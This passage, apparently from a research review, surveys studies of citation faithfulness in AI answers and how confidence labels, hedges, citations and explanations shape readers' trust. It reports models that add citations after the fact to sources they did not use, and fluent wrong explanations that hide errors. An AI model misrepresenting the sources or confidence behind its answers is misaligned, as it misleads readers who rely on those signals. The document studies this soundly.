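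Partial support is so common in these studies that the scoring rule can change the conclusion. In *OpenBioRQ*, 37% of citations fully supported their claims, and 84% supported them at least partly. The strict figure is more useful to someone who plans to rely on a sentence without reading its source, while the lenient figure is closer to how often a citation leads to a useful source.

### Citations added after the answer

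A model can produce an answer from what it learned in training and then add a citation to a source that fits. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this *post-rationalization* in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. Their example is the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", with a citation to a document that contains exactly those words. The citation is correct, but they call it *faithful* only if the document also influenced what the model wrote.

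Some systems add citations afterward by design, by writing an answer first and then searching for support. In others, the model writes the answer and the citations together, and nobody can tell from the text which came first. Wallat and colleagues test this by planting words:

1. The model answers a question from several retrieved passages, with citations.
2. The researchers copy a few words from the answer into a passage that the model didn't cite for them.
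3. The model answers the same question again.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage.

The original source is still available, so a model that cites what it used should have no reason to switch to the altered passage. Command R+, a model built for answering from documents, cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it was a random passage, 57% when it was a relevant passage the model hadn't cited before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

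Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a control in which they planted nothing. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article about Ledger. When they added four words from this answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

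Khan and Bhuyan's control shows why raw citation rates can mislead. If a model has already cited a passage for another sentence, it will probably cite it again whether or not anyone plants words there. When they counted any citation of such a passage, the rate was 79% to 90% with planted words and 100% without them. This casts some doubt on the 55% for Command R+. Khan and Bhuyan's main test avoids the problem by using relevant passages that the answer hadn't cited. The citation moved for 145 of 1,123 sentences (about 13%) on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, but for only 3% on questions based on other web pages.

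They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None was clearly better than the original, and one was slightly worse on one set of questions. The test would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more. As with stated confidence, a reward that ignores citations does not train a model to improve them.

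Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but their test shows only that matching words can attract a citation. The first citation of the Ledger article may still have been faithful. The test would also miss a model that adds citations after writing its answer by looking for passages with the right meaning. The researchers also suggest that a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite the one with the planted words, since it does contain them.

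A correct citation is equally useful for checking a sentence whether or not the model used the source. Faithfulness, meaning whether the model used the source to produce its answer, matters more if the reader takes the citation as showing where the answer came from. That reader would take five citations to mean that the model used five sources, when it may have generated one claim from its training and then found five pages that repeat it.

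### Asking again with only the cited passage

Another way to test a citation is to check whether the model gives the same answer from the cited text alone. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, asked models questions about long documents and had them list the sentences that supported each answer. They then asked the same model the same question with only those sentences. If the answer changed, the sentences hadn't been enough to produce it.

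Averaged over five sets of 500 questions, the passages failed to reproduce the answer 26% of the time for GPT-4o, 35% for GPT-4o mini and 47% for Gemini 2 Flash. The average across the three models is a little over a third, though the paper's summary puts it at roughly half. All three models are old by now, and newer ones may do better.

Models don't seem to have often passed the test by answering from memory, which could work whatever passage they were given. When the researchers gave GPT-4o 1% of the document, chosen by its similarity to the question, it reproduced its original answer only 9% to 23% of the time.

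Lin and colleagues also built BLIP, software that searches for a small set of sentences that does reproduce the answer. They use it, for example, on a database of police records, where a journalist may have to search a 35-page document for the names of officers who used force. Removing one sentence at a time until the answer changes would take more than two hours even for a much shorter document. BLIP uses shortcuts that make the search take about as long as asking the original question.

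The resulting record-based label means that the model gives this answer when it sees only these sentences. This is useful to a journalist, who can read a few lines instead of 35 pages. The answer may still be wrong, because a model that misreads a sentence will often misread it again.

### Unverifiable claims and false ones

Most of these studies count a claim as unsupported when the source doesn't mention it, but such a claim may still be true. An audit of LLMPEDIA, an encyclopedia that language models wrote from memory, shows how much the number of unsupported claims can differ from the number of false ones.

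Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, describe how the models wrote it. GPT-5 mini began with an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote articles on the subjects it had linked to, then on the subjects linked from those, and so on to about a million articles. The researchers checked a sample of claims against Wikipedia and selected websites. The subjects became more obscure with each step away from the first article:

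| Steps from the first article | Subjects covered by Wikipedia | True | False | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The share of claims confirmed as true fell by 38 percentage points, but the share shown to be false never rose above 2%. Counting every unconfirmed claim as an error would make the model's error rate appear to rise from 6% to 44%.

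Unverifiable claims can't be assumed to be about as accurate as the rest. An invented detail about an obscure person may have no source that contradicts it, so it will count as unverifiable instead of false. At six steps, anywhere from 56% to 99% of claims could be true. More evidence can settle some of the unverifiable ones. For an article about a computational linguistics conference, Wikipedia confirmed four of ten claims, and a wider web search confirmed five of the other six.

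A reader who sees a label such as "no source found" should therefore look further rather than reject the claim. The label also depends on where the software searched, so it is more useful if it lists the places searched.

### Cited and uncited claims in the same answer

Amani and colleagues come closest to testing whether sentences with citations are right more often than those without, which matters to readers who can't check everything. They split answers into individual claims, looked for a page that supported each one, and had a model with web search rate how factual each claim was on a five-point scale.

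| Where they found support | ChatGPT, users' conversations | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The citation attached to the claim | 3.47 | 3.47 | 3.00 | 3.41 |
| Another citation in the answer | 3.35 | 3.07 | 3.08 | 3.23 |
| A search result that the answer didn't cite | 3.33 | 2.88 | 2.94 | 3.11 |
| Nowhere | 2.84 | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.86 |

Supported claims had higher ratings than unsupported claims for every model. Whether the answer cited the supporting page mattered less. GPT-5.3 was the only model whose claims were rated clearly higher when the attached citation supported them than when an uncited search result did. For the other three models, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

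The comparison groups claims by whether the researchers found support for them, not by whether they had citations. A claim whose citation doesn't support it belongs in one of the lower rows, and the other studies suggest that there are many such claims. If half of ChatGPT's cited claims had the top row's average and half had the bottom row's, cited claims would average 3.16, which is lower than the average for claims based on search results that ChatGPT never cited.

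The ratings may also partly measure how easy a claim is to confirm. The rating model searched the web, so it would have more easily confirmed claims that some web page supports. Some of the claims without support may be true but hard to verify, as with the obscure articles in LLMPEDIA.

A bad citation may not reveal much about the rest of an answer, either. *OpenBioRQ* found no detectable link between citing the wrong paper and whether the rest of the answer was well grounded, but did not rule one out. An engineer who finds that page [3] doesn't mention debug logs being ten times larger has good reason to doubt that number, but only weak evidence about the other four sentences.

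## How readers respond to labels

Many readers never open the pages an answer cites. The effect of a citation or other label on these readers depends on what they think and do when they see it.

Some researchers think labels help people rely on the right claims and check the doubtful ones. Others think labels mostly reassure readers, because a percentage, a tag or a link makes an answer look careful, and people then trust it more whether or not it is right.

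Both can be true of the same label. In the first example, 18 of the 100 tagged claims were wrong. The table shows how many of those errors a reader would find on average by checking either 40 or 10 claims. A reader without the tags picks claims at random, while a reader with them starts with the claims that have the weakest tags.

| Claims checked | No tags | Informative tags | Decorative tags |
|---|---|---|---|
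| 40 | 7.2 | 12 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 6 | 1.8 |

Informative labels help readers find more errors for the same amount of checking. But a reader who feels reassured and checks only the ten claims labeled "assumed" finds 6 errors, fewer than a reader who sees no labels and checks 40 claims. If the labels are uninformative, the reassured reader finds about 2. The dispute is therefore partly about how informative labels are and partly about whether readers check less when they see them.

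### Confident and doubtful wording

People respond strongly to how confident an answer sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often they relied on an answer that began with a given phrase:

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
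| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 ratings per phrase, so the mid-range figures are imprecise. Still, people relied on "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence, as often as on "I'm fairly sure". They may treat an unlabeled answer as a fairly confident one.

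Relying on confident wording helps readers only if confidently worded answers are more often right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's answer with its explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, measured by its token probabilities. The table shows how well each measure distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

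| Model and questions | AUROC: model's internal confidence | AUROC: readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models had useful information about which answers were right, but little of it reached the readers. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

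In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", in explanations of different lengths. Readers gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. The extra length didn't help them spot errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the statement of confidence. Both figures are slightly lower than with the models' ordinary explanations, probably because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence.

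To estimate the effect of accurate labels, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The improvement may be smaller in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence fairly evenly.

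Wording that matched the model's confidence improved people's estimates, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Few participants knew the subjects. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only someone who has another way of finding the right one. The engineer can read the export's log, but these participants had only their own knowledge and the model's explanation.

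Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people yes-or-no medical questions and let them consult other sources. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers included first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but…"), people agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but…") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

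The researchers had added the doubt at random to right and wrong answers, so people couldn't have used it to tell which answers were wrong. The improvement seems to have come from general caution, since people accepted fewer wrong answers. Even an uninformative hedge can therefore help people who would otherwise trust a system too much, though not in the way supporters of labels usually have in mind.

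### Interviews, a survey and an experiment

These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, or a fictional system. In a much larger study published in October 2026, *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users in the United States, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151. They studied confidence and sources as two kinds of "factuality indicators", their term for labels that help people judge an answer.

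Interviewees aged 16 to 29 looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a medicine. All of them wanted to know how confident the chatbot was. One said he would use this to decide "how much research I should put in myself", which is the intended use of such labels.

Interview participants disagreed about what a confidence label meant. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, some the share of the answer that was accurate, and others how closely the answer followed its source. One woman understood high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during the interview. In effect, participants who thought the label described sourcing or checking were reading a degree label as a basis label or a process label. A reader who takes "85%" to mean "verified" has no reason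 to check an important answer, as they would if they took it to mean "85% likely to be right".

Interviewees also wanted sources, which they saw as evidence they could inspect. They preferred short quotes to bare links because quotes are quicker to check. But one said she probably wouldn't check a source if she was in a rush, and another had followed links to websites that didn't exist.

In the survey, 947 of the 1,000 respondents said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, 39 said never and 14 said always. Those who verified answers most often searched online or reviewed the sources the chatbot gave. Asking the chatbot for a confidence level was one of the least common methods. Yet 79% of respondents said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice, and 42% said so even for games and role-playing.

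For the experiment, each participant looked at a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question. It was about caring for a snake plant, calculating the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure medicine. Half of the answers were designed to be wrong. The wrong medical answer, for example, gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg. Below the answer, participants saw one of the following:

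- no indicator
- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same information in a chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources, with wording in the answer that expressed high or low confidence

Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, the averages were:

| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 3.77 |
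| Wrong answers | 3.62 |
| High confidence | 3.77 |
| Low confidence | 3.62 |

The confidence indicator shifted ratings by 0.15 points, as much as the answer's correctness did. The two effects were roughly independent, so adding them suggests that a wrong answer with high confidence would get about 3.69 and a right answer with low confidence about 3.70. People rated right answers only slightly higher than wrong ones, and a misleading indicator was enough to cancel that difference.

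The kind of indicator also mattered slightly. Before participants learned whether the answer was right, they trusted answers with a plain confidence label most, then those with source icons, then those with percentages, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. Percentages may have been at a disadvantage because "30%" may sound worse than "low confidence". The differences were at most about a fifth of a standard deviation, and ratings often didn't differ from those of people who saw no indicator. Medical answers got lower accuracy and trust ratings than the others.

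The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. The differences between indicators disappeared, and participants now trusted right answers more than wrong ones by almost two standard deviations. Warren and colleagues conclude that people ultimately judge a chatbot by its accuracy. But this result is weak evidence against labels, because a label is meant to help people who don't yet know whether an answer is right. Outside an experiment, they may never find out, and they could decide whether to take the 500 mg based on their first impression.

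Trust also fell more after a high-confidence indicator (0.57 points) than after a low-confidence one (0.41 points), averaged over right and wrong answers. The researchers recommend cautious indicators partly for this reason. Some of the difference may reflect a higher starting point, since high-confidence indicators had raised people's trust before they learned whether the answer was right.

The experiment tests whether labels reassure readers better than it tests whether labels help them. High- and low-confidence labels appeared equally often with right and wrong answers, so they could not help readers tell which answers were right. Participants also saw only a screenshot, with no link to click and no decision to make, so their small reactions may understate how people respond when they need an answer.

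### Trust in citations

Source icons in a screenshot can only reassure readers, whereas working citations can be checked, though few people do so. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each, on any subject, and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, answers came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were the top Google results for the text of the answer. For others, they were links chosen at random from other people's questions.

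People trusted answers more when they included citations. The researchers report that this was true even when the citations were random, though random citations increased trust less than relevant ones did. People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The software searched for the relevant links after producing the answers, so even those links were not the answers' sources.

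Participants moved the mouse over a link's number, which showed its address, for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Clicking a link requires moving the mouse over it first, so they opened citations for at most 9.8% of these answers. Respondents to Warren and colleagues' survey named reviewing sources as one of their most common ways of checking, but people may overstate how often they do it. The participants in the citation experiment also had less reason to check, since they had made up their questions for a paid study.

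Random citations seem to stop raising trust once people look at them. When people had looked at the random citations, their average trust rating for the answers was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. More generally, people who looked at citations trusted the answers less. Ding and colleagues think this is because doubtful people check more, but some people may have become doubtful because of what they saw, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

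These results favor the view that citations reassure readers. A citation raises trust before anyone checks it, and the cited page often fails to support the sentence. But people trusted relevant citations more than random ones, so those who check can learn something. According to Warren and colleagues, a 2025 experiment led by Kim found that people who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on an AI's answer, although they still relied on some wrong answers.

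### Wrong advice without labels

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examined the effects of bad AI advice. In an experiment with 310 people, access to AI cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%. In a different experiment, which measured confidence, that share fell from 17% to 1% and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, in figures that combine several groups. The study made headlines in July 2026, and Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reported the fall from 44% to 3% alongside the accuracy and confidence figures, although they come from different experiments.

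The five experiments had 3,132 participants in total. Each person answered the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, to rule out sensible trust in a good tool as an explanation for people's reliance on it. Because of this choice, the drop in accuracy does not show how AI advice affects accuracy in general. Newer models answered many of the questions correctly when the researchers tried them.

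In the experiment that measured confidence, when no money was at stake, people without AI were right 28% of the time and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100. With AI, they were right 10% of the time and rated their confidence at 76. If the ratings are read as probabilities, AI advice widened the gap between average confidence and accuracy from 2 points to 66.

In the last experiment, the AI advice appeared automatically and came from 18 stored answers, of which one or two would have counted as correct. Copying every suggestion would therefore have scored about 6% to 11%. Participants who saw the advice with no money at stake scored 7% and said "I don't know" 1% of the time. When the researchers paid 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, participants with AI advice scored 14% and said "I don't know" 7% of the time. Paid participants without AI advice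 scored 27% and said "I don't know" 39% of the time.

No group in any of the experiments saw a confidence label, so the study can't show whether "low confidence" would have made people say "I don't know" more often. The stored answers were plain assertions, often with convincing details. One described a character's pet as a female capuchin monkey, though in the film it is a cat. The study shows how readily people accept an unlabeled answer, which fits the high reliance on "I would answer it's". That finding strengthens the case for trying labels, but the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Steyvers and colleagues are better evidence on whether labels work.

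### Whether explanations help readers catch errors

Readers also judge an answer by the explanation that comes with it. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, April 2026) proposes measuring *error verifiability*, or how well an explanation lets readers tell whether the answer is right. Counting correct judgments alone would be misleading, because if a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time without catching any errors.

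Their measure first asks a rater to judge each answer without the explanation. This sorts the answers into four groups, and the score is the average of the rater's accuracy in each group after seeing the explanation:

$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\bigl(v_{\text{wrong, missed}} + v_{\text{wrong, caught}} + v_{\text{right, doubted}} + v_{\text{right, accepted}}\bigr)$$

For example, "wrong, missed" covers wrong answers that the rater accepted before seeing the explanation. A reader who accepts everything gets 0 in the first two groups and 1 in the others, for a score of 0.5, the same as guessing.

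The researchers tested this with 19 students and 40 competition math problems. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. This is a difference of four judgments out of 152, so the explanations may not have reduced accuracy, but they evidently did little to improve it.

All the larger tests used AI models as raters. The models' agreement with the students was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers describe this as high, but it makes the results only a rough guide to how people would respond.

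Training that made models more accurate did not make their errors easier to catch. For Tulu 3.1 8B, a small open model, the raters caught 72% of the "wrong, missed" errors on grade-school math problems after one stage of training and 60% after the next, which trained the model on preferred answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes all explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to have the lowest verifiability.

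They also tested whether confidence wording would help. They ranked a model's answers by its confidence, measured in three ways (token probabilities, stated confidence and P(True)), and rewrote the least confident ones to sound uncertain. If the wording were informative, hedging only some of the answers should work best. But in most cases, the best result came from hedging all of them or none, and the gain was usually below 0.02.

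This seems to conflict with the improvement that Steyvers and colleagues found when wording matched confidence. Zhu and colleagues attribute their result to the models' confidence, which didn't predict well enough which answers were wrong. If they are right, the result reflects the limits of those models more than the limits of hedging, and a model that better recognizes its own errors might do better. The raters also differed, and AI judges that can solve a math problem themselves need a hedge less than people who don't know the subject.

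Adding new information worked better than changing the wording. In one method, a model compared the explanation with other answers to the same question and noted where they disagreed. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each factual claim, and the rewritten explanation marked the doubtful ones. The table shows the range of changes in $v_{\text{bal}}$ across three small open models and two question sets of each type.

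| Change to the explanation | Math problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler language | −0.080 to +0.020 | −0.011 to +0.043 |
| Notes on disagreement with other answers | +0.024 to +0.083 | −0.069 to +0.036 |
| Marks from an outside fact-checker | not tested | +0.026 to +0.086 |

The fact-checker's marks, which label individual claims, improved verifiability for every model and both sets of factual questions. The gains are modest, but they support the view that labels help readers when the labels add information from outside the model that wrote the answer.

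### How labels can mislead

Even accurate labels can have side effects, such as a reassuring tag that stops people from checking a claim. The evidence for these effects in AI outputs is uneven. The interviewee who took high confidence to mean "already double-checked" described this one, and experiments show that confident wording and citations make people trust AI answers more. But none of the studies above gave people a "verified" tag and counted how often they checked the claim. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people given five citations were more likely to look at any of them than people given one were to look at theirs, though they also had more links to move the mouse over.

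Another side effect is that claims without a warning seem more accurate when others have one. Research on fact-checkers' warnings on news headlines calls this the *implied truth effect*. It is plausible that it also occurs with AI answers, but none of these studies tested that.

Readers can reasonably draw a conclusion from a missing warning. Suppose software checks the first 50 of 100 claims and flags all 9 errors among them. The second 50, which are unchecked, also contain 9 errors. Of the 91 unflagged claims, 82 (90%) are right, including all 41 in the first half but only 41 of the 50 (82%) in the second. A reader who takes every missing flag to mean "checked and fine" will trust the second half too much. Marking those claims "not checked" would avoid the problem. A missing flag is more informative from a tool such as FaithDetector, which judges every claim in a work report.

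People may also stop noticing a tag that appears on everything. The best-known examples come from other settings, such as hospital alarms that sound so often that staff stop responding. US intelligence agencies create a similar risk by habitually defaulting to "moderate" confidence. For chatbots, the closest equivalent is the standard disclaimer. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, an answer with the correct labetalol dose and an answer with a dose five times too high both ended with advice to consult a healthcare professional, which is sensible but couldn't help anyone tell the two answers apart.

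The AI raters in Zhu and colleagues' test did about as well when every answer sounded uncertain as when only the least confident answers sounded that way. They judged each answer separately, so they had no chance to get used to the hedges. A person who reads "I'm not sure, but…" before every answer for a month might learn to skip it. The experiment by Kim and colleagues couldn't have detected this because people answered just one set of questions.
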